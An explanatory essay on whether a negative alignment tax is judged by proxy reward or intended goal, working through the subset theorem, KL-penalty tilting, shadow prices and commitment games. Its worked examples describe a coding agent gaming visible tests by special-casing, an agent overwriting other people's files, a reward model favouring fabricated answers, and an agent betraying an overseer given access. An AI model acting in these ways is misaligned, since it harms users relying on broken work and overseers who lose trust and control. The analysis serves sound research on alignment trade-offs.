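# Is a negative alignment tax measured against the proxy reward or the intended goal?

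## What is an alignment tax, and what would make it negative?

An alignment tax is the performance an AI system loses when its developers make it safer. For example, if a company trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and the chatbot then solves fewer mathematics problems, that drop is the tax. The tax is negative when the safer system scores higher than the same system without the safety measure. Some researchers call this an alignment bonus.

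The sign of the tax matters because a developer who gives up performance for safety risks losing customers to one who doesn't. If a safety measure improves performance, even a purely self-interested developer would adopt it without being persuaded or compelled. Whether a measure does this depends on what counts as performance, and people who disagree about negative taxes often define performance differently.

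### Where the term comes from

The idea began as a claim about time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued, without using the word "tax", that aligning an advanced AI (getting it to pursue what its makers want) means extra code, extra testing and fewer shortcuts. He compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other cuts every possible corner. In the text on the Alignment Forum, he proposed that the careful project would by default need at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He drew much of his case from ordinary engineering. Rockets would be far cheaper to design if explosions were acceptable, and NASA got nearly bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line.

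The term came later, and the earliest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave at the EA Global conference in August 2019. He credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and called the tax the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Under his post about the talk, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah described the tax as extra technical cost for safety, and pointed out that Christiano's diagram applied it to alignment but not to competence. A negative tax would blur that division, since one measure would then serve both alignment and competence.

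The reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned alternative. The cost can be developer time, computing power or lost performance. The entry's scale runs from "No Tax", where an aligned system loses no performance, to "Max Tax", where it loses all of it, with reality expected to fall in between. The scale does not include gains, though the further reading on GreaterWrong's *Alignment Tax* page, an alternative view of the same entry, includes a September 2024 post titled "The case for a negative alignment tax".

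Time, effort and lost performance are different enough that it helps to separate them. Jan Leike, one of the leads of OpenAI's alignment team when it built the chatbot precursor InstructGPT, did so in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a regression in what the system can do, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work: researchers' time, computing power, pay for the people who give feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of what it cost to develop GPT-3, the model underneath it.
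- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. By the time he wrote, he thought three would do.

These can move in opposite directions. A safety measure might take six months to build but produce a better product, and a single figure for "the tax" would hide that. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of adding synthetic data about AI to a model's early training, still combines them, counting both implementation complexity and degraded general capabilities as the "safety tax". The argument over negative taxes is about performance, so from here on "alignment tax" means the performance tax alone.

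### A subtraction with a blank in it

Leike defines the performance tax relative to a particular capability X, and this dependence causes most of the difficulty. If the aligned model performs worse on X than the unaligned model, there is a tax *on X*. He also suggested converting the loss into compute. If the aligned model has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one to match the unaligned model on X, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%. This version is easier to convert into money, but it still depends on the choice of X.

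Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the tax as an evaluation score before safety training minus the score after it. In slightly more general form:

$$\text{tax}(M) = M(\text{system without the constraint}) - M(\text{system with it})$$

The alignment tax of a safety constraint is the system's score on a metric M without the constraint minus its score with it, so a positive tax is a loss and a negative tax is a gain. A safety constraint is any rule or penalty that removes or discourages some behaviour the system could otherwise have chosen. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) offers an especially clean comparison. Its safety measure was a long prompt of model conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, so the same model could take the same test with and without the prompt.

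The formula leaves the choice of M open, and that choice can greatly change the answer. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) applied one training method to one small model and found almost no loss on an information-extraction task, a slight loss on a formatting task and a severe loss on a routing task. Changing M can also flip the sign. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported that InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several public language tests, but human raters preferred its answers by a wide margin. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that the studies people cite on the alignment tax measure different aspects of the trade-off, and recommends measuring safety, fit with preferences and usefulness together.

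### Policies, rewards and what the designer wanted

The available measures are easier to describe with a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces these terms with a thermostat. The *policy* is the system's rule for choosing actions, such as "turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise". The *reward* is the score, which is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. This reward leaves out the heating bill, so if the owner cares about the bill, a policy can earn a perfect score and still not do what the owner wants.

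A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible responses to a prompt. Nobody can write a formula for a good response, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to score responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on those examples. Next, the contractors ranked competing outputs, and the team trained a reward model to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher.

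The score at the end of this chain is an imperfect measure of what anyone wants. The reward model imperfectly predicts the contractors' choices, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that those choices are the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than human values more broadly. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

Because a policy can go wrong by chasing a proxy too hard, developers usually keep it near its starting point. That starting point is the *base policy*, the model as it was before the optimisation in question. The usual measure of drift from it is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two sets of probabilities:

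$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

P is the trained policy's probability distribution and Q is the base policy's. Suppose the base policy chooses between two responses with a 50% chance of each. If training leaves those chances unchanged, the divergence is zero. If training shifts them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. In standard training, the optimiser maximises the reward minus β times this divergence. The developer sets β, and a larger value keeps the trained policy closer to the base policy. This penalty is itself a constraint, so one can ask how much it lowers performance, just as one can for an explicit safety rule.

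M could be any of four things. The *proxy reward* is whatever training or search actually optimises, such as the thermostat's score or the reward model's output. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants from the system, whether or not the reward captures it, and it has two versions. The *task goal* is the useful work, leaving out safety, and the *whole goal* is the useful work minus the harm done along the way. The *benchmark score* is a result on a fixed public test. Leike notes that researchers had mostly measured performance taxes on benchmarks, which missed much of what he called "usability". He adds that pretrained models are hard to work with, and that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size.

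### A hundred programs

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision) 100 programs to write, and rewards it for each one that passes a set of tests. Because the agent can see the tests, it can earn the reward by special-casing, which means writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without computing them. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the proxy through behaviour that doesn't serve the goal.

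With no constraint, the agent passes the visible tests on 95 tasks, but only 55 of the programs work. After the developer adds a rule against special-casing, the agent passes on only 70 tasks, but 68 of the programs work, because some of the effort that went into gaming the tests now goes into writing software. In this example, every working program passes its tests, and each broken program that passes loses one point because somebody will rely on it.

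| Yardstick | Without the rule | With the rule | Tax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proxy reward (visible tests passed) | 95 | 70 | +25 |
| Task goal (programs that work) | 55 | 68 | −13 |
| Whole goal (working programs less broken ones that passed) | 15 | 66 | −51 |

An engineer watching the training score would see a loss of 25 and might reasonably conclude that the rule greatly reduces performance. But the customer gets 13 more working programs, and both figures are correct. The table has no benchmark row because the result on a public set of programming puzzles could be a gain, a loss or no change, depending on how closely the puzzles resemble the developer's tasks and whether their tests can be gamed.

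*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a written specification and visible tests that exercise each feature separately. It held back other tests that combine those features as real use would. An agent that had built what the specification describes should pass both sets, so the paper measured reward hacking as the difference in pass rates. Every frontier agent reached the ceiling on the visible tests, but the gap remained and was larger for smaller models. These results make the kind of gap in the table's "without" column believable, though the table's numbers are artificial. They provide little evidence about the "with" column, because measuring a tax requires comparing the same agent with and without a constraint.

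Now suppose that the agent has also been overwriting files that belong to other people, and that the damage comes to 20 points. The developer leaves the special-casing rule in place and adds a permissions rule, which confines the agent to its own project folder. Five tasks really did need access to something outside the folder, and the agent can no longer complete them. Visible passes fall from 70 to 65 and working programs from 68 to 63, so the permissions rule has a tax of +5 on the proxy reward and +5 on the task goal. Once the file damage is in the accounts, the whole goal stood at 46 before this rule and stands at 61 after it, a tax of −15. (Counting the damage leaves the special-casing rule's −51 alone, since it takes 20 points off both sides.)

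The arithmetic generalises. If the whole goal is useful work less harm, then

$$\text{tax}(\text{whole goal}) = \text{tax}(\text{task goal}) - \text{harm avoided}$$

and the left side is negative exactly when the measure avoids more harm than it costs in work. But that is simply what it means for a safety measure to be worth having. A blunt, costly rule that made the agent much less useful would still have a negative tax by this standard, provided that the harm it prevented was large enough. So a gain on the whole goal, taken alone, shouldn't surprise anybody, and it does little to ease the competitive worry. The owners of the overwritten files bear that damage, while the developer loses the sale of five programs.

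More surprisingly, the special-casing rule improved the useful work itself, even with harm left out of the measurement. A customer with no interest in safety would pay for that improvement. This is the version of the negative tax that people dispute.

The example can't settle the dispute because its numbers were chosen to produce this result. Two claims need testing. The first, which is mathematical, is that a safety constraint cannot raise the best attainable value of the reward the system optimises, so the tax on the proxy reward is never below zero at the optimum. The second, which is largely empirical, is that the same constraint can still improve performance on the task goal when that reward is a flawed proxy for the goal.

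## Can a constraint raise the best attainable value of the reward being optimised?

A constraint cannot raise the best attainable value of the reward if the reward and the environment stay the same and the optimiser finds the best policy available to it. Real training sometimes violates each of these conditions.

### The subset theorem

Let Π be the set of all policies open to the system, and let J(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns. A safety constraint divides Π into permitted and forbidden policies. *Guardian* (2025), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, does this with a checking function that marks each action in each situation as permissible or not. A policy belongs to the permitted set, Π_safe, only if it never takes an action that the function rules out. Every policy in Π_safe is also in Π, and it follows that

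$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} J(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi)$$

To prove this, take the best permitted policy. It is also a member of Π, so the best policy in Π must earn at least as much. (If no single policy is best, the same argument works with least upper bounds in place of maxima.)

Suppose the agent in the example of the hundred programs had passed the visible tests on 97 tasks with the rule against special-casing and on 95 without it. Then 95 would not have been the best attainable score without the rule, because the agent could have written the same 97 programs.

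The result also covers penalties. If a developer trains the agent to maximise J minus a penalty for harm, the resulting policy is still in Π, so its score on J alone can't exceed the maximum of J over Π.

### When the cost is zero, and what a shadow price measures

The maximum reward is the same with and without the constraint when the constraint permits at least one of the best policies in Π. A constraint *binds* when it excludes all of them, and the best permitted policy then scores strictly lower.

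*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety limits lowered the best performance on some simulated robot tasks but not on others. It compares soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, with a version that has a safety layer, which adjusts actions that would carry the robot towards a limit such as a wall. In one task a drone followed a moving target around an obstacle, and in another a simple robot arm struck an air-hockey puck by controlling its own acceleration. Unconstrained SAC performed better on both by breaking the safety limits, though the safe version came close. On other tasks, the paper concludes that the best policy was already safe.

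Whether a constraint binds also depends on the reward. Suppose a language model can give two responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the base policy gives each half the time. If training maximises the reward alone, the best policy always gives the good response, so a ban on the bad one is free. Now add the usual KL penalty for drift from the base policy, with β = 1. The best policy then has a known form:

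$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀(y) is the base policy's probability of response y, and r(y) is its reward. The formula never reduces a probability to zero. In this example it gives the good response 73% of the time, for a total (reward minus penalty) of 0.62. Banning the bad response completely moves the model further from the base policy and lowers the total to 0.31. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) likewise concludes that, for language models generally, developers who train with a KL penalty and get close to the optimum should expect to give up some average return to make bad outputs rarer.

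Many constraints have an adjustable limit. Without any rule, the agent in the example of the hundred programs passed the tests with 40 broken programs. Suppose the developer caps the number of such programs instead of banning special-casing outright, and that the best attainable scores are these:

| Special-cased programs allowed | Best attainable proxy reward | Reward lost per program of tightening |
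|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 95 | – |
| 30 | 93 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 88 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 70 | 1.0 |

The right-hand column approximates the *shadow price*, dV/db, which is the rate at which the best attainable reward V(b) rises as the developer loosens the limit b. It is never negative, because loosening a limit only adds policies to the permitted set. Above a limit of 40 it is zero, because the agent has no use for the extra allowance.

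A shadow price applies only near the limit where it is measured. A developer who found a shadow price of 0.2 at a limit of 35 and multiplied it by 40 would predict that a full ban loses 8 passes, when the actual loss is 25. Shadow prices also rely on smooth trade-offs. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, a course text, proves that suitable prices exist when the objective and the constraints are convex, which rules out all-or-nothing jumps. Suppose that special-casing earned nothing until the agent had done it ten times, and then earned a great deal. At a limit of five, the shadow price would be zero, even though the agent was losing a lot of reward because of the constraint.

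### An agent with utility A

People can easily overstate the theorem, as an argument on LessWrong shows. A September 2024 post arguing for a negative alignment tax described its best case as a safety technique that improved capabilities so clearly that every competitive developer would have to adopt it. One commenter objected that, in the limit, agents are probably taxed by having to serve goals other than their own. The commenter wrote that an agent with utility function A (a numerical measure of how much it values each outcome) is "definitely going to be less capable" of achieving A if it is also aligned to utility function B. The post's authors replied that this was why they wanted an agent whose utility function includes the utility of others. The alignment goals would then be the agent's own.

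The theorem supports "no more capable", which is weaker than the commenter's claim of "less capable". That claim also requires B to bind. If a delivery robot's fastest route already avoids the flower beds, requiring it to protect the flowers doesn't reduce its deliveries.

In practice, two different goals will often conflict at least slightly, so the commenter may well be right in most cases. But the loss can be very small. Suppose the robot delivers the most parcels at a certain speed, and that driving x km/h slower loses x² parcels a day but adds 10x points to pedestrian comfort. If the robot maximises parcels plus w times comfort, it slows down by 5w km/h. At w = 0.2 it gives up one parcel for 10 points of comfort, and at w = 1 it gives up 25 parcels for 50 points. The first small reductions in speed lose few parcels because the number delivered barely changes near its maximum.

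The authors' reply doesn't refute the theorem, because it changes the objective. An agent built to maximise A + B incurs no tax on A + B, since nothing restricts its pursuit of that sum, but it still can't score higher on A alone than the best agent built to maximise A. They also suspected that such a design could have a negative tax because many social skills may depend on taking other people's interests into account. They could be right, but a gain on A itself would require one of the theorem's assumptions to fail.

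### A fixed reward

The theorem compares two maxima of the same function, but developers often change the reward when they make a system safer, for example by training a new reward model that favours refusals. If the old system averages 7.4 on the old reward and the new system averages 8.1 on the new one, the difference doesn't measure a tax, because the two scores are on different scales. Scoring both systems on the old reward makes the comparison valid, and the theorem applies again.

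It's also easy to optimise one quantity and report another. In the two-response example, training maximised the reward minus a drift penalty, and the ban lowered that total from 0.62 to 0.31. But the average reward rose from 0.73 to 1, because the model always gave the good response. A chart of reward alone would show a tax of −0.27 at the exact optimum. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the full quantity the optimiser maximises.

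### An optimiser that finds the optimum

Real training rarely finds the best policy, so the score a system attains usually falls short of the best score available. Write V for the best attainable reward and ε for the learner's shortfall from it. The tax on attained scores is then

$$\text{tax}_{\text{attained}} = (V_{\text{all}} - V_{\text{safe}}) - (\varepsilon_{\text{all}} - \varepsilon_{\text{safe}})$$

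The first bracket is the fall in the ceiling, which by the theorem is never negative. The second is the reduction in the learner's shortfall, the gap between its ceiling and the reward it reaches. Suppose a constraint lowers the ceiling from 95 to 90, but the learner reaches 75 with the constraint and 60 without it. The ceiling falls by 5 and the shortfall shrinks by 20, from 35 to 15, so the attained tax is 5 − 20 = −15.

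A constraint can shrink the shortfall by narrowing the search. A learner that tries actions at random may waste most of its attempts on movements that achieve nothing, and a rule that excludes many of those movements leaves more attempts for useful ones. The hardest task that Magliano and colleagues tried may be an example. A simulated industrial robot arm had to hit an air-hockey puck into the opponent's goal while avoiding collisions and staying within its joint limits and the space around the table. SAC learned to score goals with the safety layer. Magliano and colleagues left unconstrained SAC out of the comparison on this task because, they wrote, it could not learn in such a complex setting without the constraint information.

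This is good evidence that a constrained learner can attain more than an unconstrained one, but weaker evidence that narrowing the search causes the improvement. The safety layer contains equations for how the robot moves and where its limits lie, so it gives the learner knowledge as well as removing options. A fairer test would give the unconstrained learner the same knowledge without enforcing the limits. The team also plotted goals and puck speed instead of the reward that SAC maximised, though on this task those measures probably rise with the reward.

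A second case comes from reinforcement learning on language models, where the constraint is a limit on drift. In *CPGD* (2025), a study of training stability, almost all the standard methods collapsed partway through training, after their policies began to shift erratically. Adding a drift term to one of them, GRPO, kept the shifts within a reasonable range and prevented the collapse. *CPGD* also notes that stopping early or taking smaller training steps can partly prevent collapse. Some of the benefit therefore comes from compensating for poor tuning, and a better-tuned learner would gain less.

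Constraints can also make learning worse. When *Kevin* (2025), a model trained to write code for graphics processors, was producing nonsensical and repetitive outputs, its developers tried a small KL penalty, but the reward levelled off. They then aggressively limited the size of each training update instead, which worked. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general problem, in which heavy penalties for early safety violations can trap an agent in a mediocre policy because it stops exploring risky regions where the reward may be higher.

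The robot experiments show the same problem on a smaller scale. An earlier version of the safety layer damped movements both towards and away from a limit, so a robot that reached the limit had trouble leaving it. When Magliano and colleagues damped only movements towards the limit, the robots learned faster and generally ended up performing better. The air-hockey arm needed some constraint to learn at all, but it did better with a less restrictive one.

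The attained tax can therefore be negative even when measured on the proxy reward. But this depends on the particular learner and its training budget, and the negative tax may disappear when someone finds a better way to train the unconstrained system.

### A fixed environment

The proof also assumes that the world responds to a given policy in the same way whether or not the constraint exists. This is true of a wall or a set of software tests, but not of people who can see the constraint and act on it.

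Suppose an overseer is deciding whether to give an AI agent access to a computer system. With access, the agent earns 10 if it behaves honestly and 12 if it betrays the overseer. Without access, it earns nothing. The overseer gains 5 from honest use, loses 20 from betrayal and gets zero by refusing access. Both know these payoffs.

If the agent is free to betray, it will, because it gets 12 for betraying and 10 for not betraying. The overseer can work this out, so it refuses access and the agent gets 0. Now suppose that a constraint makes betrayal impossible and that the overseer can verify this. Granting access is then worth 5 to the overseer, so it agrees and the agent gets 10. The constraint has raised the agent's reward by 10, although neither side made a mistake in either case.

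| Overseer's decision | Unconstrained agent's best reward | Bound agent's best reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grants access | 12 | 10 |
| Refuses access | 0 | 0 |

The theorem holds within each row, where the overseer's decision is fixed and the unconstrained agent does at least as well as the bound agent. But the overseer's decision depends on which agent it faces. The unconstrained agent ends up in the bottom row with 0 and the bound agent in the top row with 10, so the tax is −10.

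In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling gave many examples of people who gain by losing an option. Textbooks list "the right to be sued" among a corporation's legal privileges. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, since nobody could hold it to its promises. His kidnapping example is even closer to the overseer's problem. A kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but once free, the prisoner would have every reason to inform. Both may search desperately for a way to make the promise binding and not find one.

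Schelling stressed that a commitment has to be visible to the other side. In the access game, suppose the overseer thinks the agent is bound with probability p. The overseer's expected payoff from granting access is 5p − 20(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8. A bound agent therefore gets nothing if the overseer thinks it is only 70% likely to be bound, while an unconstrained agent that the overseer thinks is 90% likely to be bound gets access, betrays the overseer and earns 12. The agent gains because the overseer believes it is bound, and the constraint helps only by making that belief justified.

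Governments face a version of the same problem, which economists call time inconsistency. A plan that is best today may no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) assumed a government with a fixed, agreed objective and full knowledge of how its actions work. They showed that choosing the best action at each moment doesn't generally maximise the objective, because economic planning is "not a game against nature". In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, its best choice is to pay for dams. People foresee this and build the houses. If the government could not build dams, people would not build there, which is the outcome it wanted.

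Their main example was inflation. In their model, unemployment is

$$u = \lambda(x^e - x) + u^*$$

where x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation that people expect, u* is the normal rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. A government can push unemployment below u* only by creating more inflation than people expect. If people understand this temptation, they expect the extra inflation, the two terms in the bracket cancel, and the country gets high inflation with unemployment still at u*. A government compelled to keep prices stable would have the same unemployment and no inflation. As Kydland and Prescott pointed out, short-sightedness isn't to blame, because the policymaker in their model takes the entire future into account.

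*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) explains the gain by distinguishing policies from outcomes. When people have rational expectations, a commitment mechanism lets a government reach outcomes that it otherwise couldn't. Similarly, the bound agent in the access game has fewer actions than the unconstrained one, but it can reach an outcome, honest use with access, that the unconstrained agent can't.

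An optimiser that can bind itself doesn't need an outside constraint to reach the higher reward. Suppose the agent can make betrayal impossible for itself, and the overseer sees this before deciding. Π now includes the option of binding itself, so the theorem holds again. The best policy in Π earns 10, and an outside constraint also yields 10, for a tax of zero. The outside constraint helps only an agent that can't commit in this way, and many agents may be unable to. Schelling noted that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves, and an AI agent that merely promises to behave gives the overseer nothing to verify.

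## How can the same constraint improve performance on the intended goal?

The subset theorem doesn't limit performance on the intended goal. A constraint can improve that performance by removing a policy that earns the highest proxy reward but serves the goal badly. The optimiser then picks the remaining policy with the highest proxy reward, which may serve the goal better or worse. To predict which, a developer needs to know how the policies with the highest proxy rewards perform on the goal.

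### Selecting on a flawed score

In *best-of-N* sampling, a language model writes several answers to a question, say 100, and a program keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Each score equals the answer's true quality plus an error. The highest score usually reflects both a good answer and a large positive error, so it tends to exceed the answer's true quality, even if the reward model is right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

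The winner's curse alone doesn't make selection harmful. Suppose worth and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 10 answers then scores about 2.18 on average and is worth about 1.09, while the best of 100 scores about 3.55 and is worth about 1.77. Half of each average score is error, but limiting the program to 10 answers instead of 100 would still lower both the average score and the average worth.

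A limit helps only if the highest-scoring answers are worse than answers that score a little lower. This can happen when the score's errors are occasionally extreme, or when a trick that raises the score also makes the answer worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can respond as selection gets stronger: it can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, the best stopping point is the paper's "hacking threshold." If it rises throughout, limiting selection can only reduce it.

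### How a KL penalty reweights responses

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is also a form of selection, and its effect on any measure has an exact formula. With π₀ again as the base policy, r as the proxy reward and λ as the weight on the drift penalty (the β of the two-response example), training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The best policy has the form given for that example. Dividing by the total Z makes the probabilities sum to 1:

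$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

This is the *tilted policy*. Substituting it into the objective shows why it is best:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_λ, so no other policy does as well. A smaller λ tilts π_λ more steeply towards high proxy rewards.

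Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, used this to calculate how much training changes any measure m, whether or not m is the reward that training optimised. Write w(y) for the exponential weight after normalising, e^{r(y)/λ}/Z. The tilted policy's average of m is the base policy's average of m times w. Since w averages 1 under the base policy, subtracting the base average of m leaves a covariance:

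$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[m] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[m] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(m, w)$$

Training therefore raises m when responses that score above average on m also tend to receive above-average weight. The weight w depends only on the proxy reward r and rises with it, so the covariance can't be negative when m is the proxy reward, but it can have either sign when m is the intended goal.

A related formula gives the effect of a small change in the penalty. Treat the current trained policy as a new base and loosen the penalty slightly:

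$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[m]}{d(1/\lambda)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(m, r)$$

For the proxy reward, the right-hand side is a variance, so tightening the penalty never raises the proxy reward. Tightening it slightly improves performance on the intended goal exactly when the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated across the trained model's current responses. A developer who checks the correlation only on the base model's responses can miss this negative correlation.

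### Three responses

Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways. An unhelpful answer has a goal value of 0, a sound answer 1, and an impressive-looking fabrication −3, because someone will act on it. The reward model gives the fabrication the highest score.

| Response | Base probability | Proxy reward | Goal value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unhelpful | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |
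| Fabricated | 0.01 | 2 | −3 |

At λ = 0.25, the exponential factors are 1 for the unhelpful answer, about 54.6 for the sound answer and about 2,981 for the fabrication. Multiplying the base probabilities by these factors gives 0.60, 21.29 and 29.81, which sum to 51.70. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of about 1%, 41% and 58%. The same calculation for other penalties gives the following results.

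| Penalty λ | Chance of fabrication | Expected proxy reward | Expected goal value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 2.00 | −3.00 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 1.56 | −1.32 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Base policy (no training) | 1% | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Raising the penalty λ from 0.25 to 1 lowers the proxy reward by 0.87 but improves performance on the intended goal by 1.80, so the alignment tax is positive on the proxy and negative on the goal. Compared with λ = 1, keeping the model at its base policy lowers the proxy reward by 0.29 and performance on the goal by 0.12. Performance on the goal peaks at λ ≈ 0.94, and raising the penalty beyond that lowers both measures.

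The covariance formula explains the reversal. At λ = 1, the fabrication's weight is about 4.3, and the covariance between goal and weight is +0.12, which is the gain from 0.36 to 0.48. At λ = 0.25, the fabrication's weight is about 58, and it alone contributes −1.90 to the covariance, far more than the other two responses can offset.

Before training, the proxy correlates fairly well with the goal (0.60 under the base policy), because fabrications are too rare to affect the correlation much. Their rarity also makes the problem easy to miss in advance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that a developer can estimate the covariance from the base model's responses without training anything, and in their experiments the estimate of the reward gain usually stabilized within a thousand samples per query. But a developer who drew only 100 samples here would have a 37% chance of seeing no fabrications,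 and would then forecast a goal value of about 0.97 for λ = 0.25 instead of −1.32.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared a model trained on a proxy with one trained on the goal under the same penalty. They showed that the difference depends on an exponential of the proxy's error divided by λ, so the same error does much more damage under a weak penalty. In the three-response example, training on the proxy instead of the goal loses 0.15 at λ = 1 and 2.29 at λ = 0.25. They caution that their analysis assumes errors average out across reward models, so it does not cover an exploit that works on all of them.

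These formulas describe an exact optimum. On a summarisation task and a safety task, the team found that best-of-N sampling came close to the theoretical limit on reward gained for a given drift, while PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, stayed well below it. The numbers in the table are therefore a better guide to strong selection than to the results of a particular training run.

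### A ban and a penalty

If the developer bans fabrications and drops the KL penalty, the model always gives the sound answer, and the proxy reward and the goal value are both 1. Compared with the model with no penalty and no ban, the tax is +1 on the proxy reward and −4 on the goal. A KL penalty alone cannot raise the goal value above 0.48, whatever its strength.

The ban does better than the penalty because the penalty discourages every change from the base policy. It limits fabrications, but also the useful shift from unhelpful answers to sound ones. Once the ban removes the fabrications, the developer can optimise the proxy as hard as possible, because the proxy and the goal rank the two remaining responses in the same order.

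This advantage depends on banning the right response. If the developer mistakenly banned sound answers, the goal value of a model trained with λ = 1 would fall from 0.48 to −0.33. A ban can also be too narrow. Suppose the model can also produce a second kind of fabrication, with a proxy reward of 1.9 and a goal value of −3. Banning only the first kind would gain nothing under full optimisation, because the model would switch to the second. A KL penalty is cruder, but it restrains both kinds even if the developer recognises neither.

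### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail simply because it omits something people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. The attributes compete for a shared resource, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another.

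Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which represents users' limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. When they optimised the proxy, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Utility ended below its starting point whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

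Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with a lot of diversity and well-being. The robot raises revenue and engagement equally by taking equally from diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
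| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The zeros in the last row illustrate a general theorem. If optimisation of the proxy settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resource for something the proxy includes.

Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum isn't always a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need stronger assumptions to guarantee a loss. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns often produce the first condition. The theorem describes where optimisation ends, but not how long it improves results on the intended goal before that.

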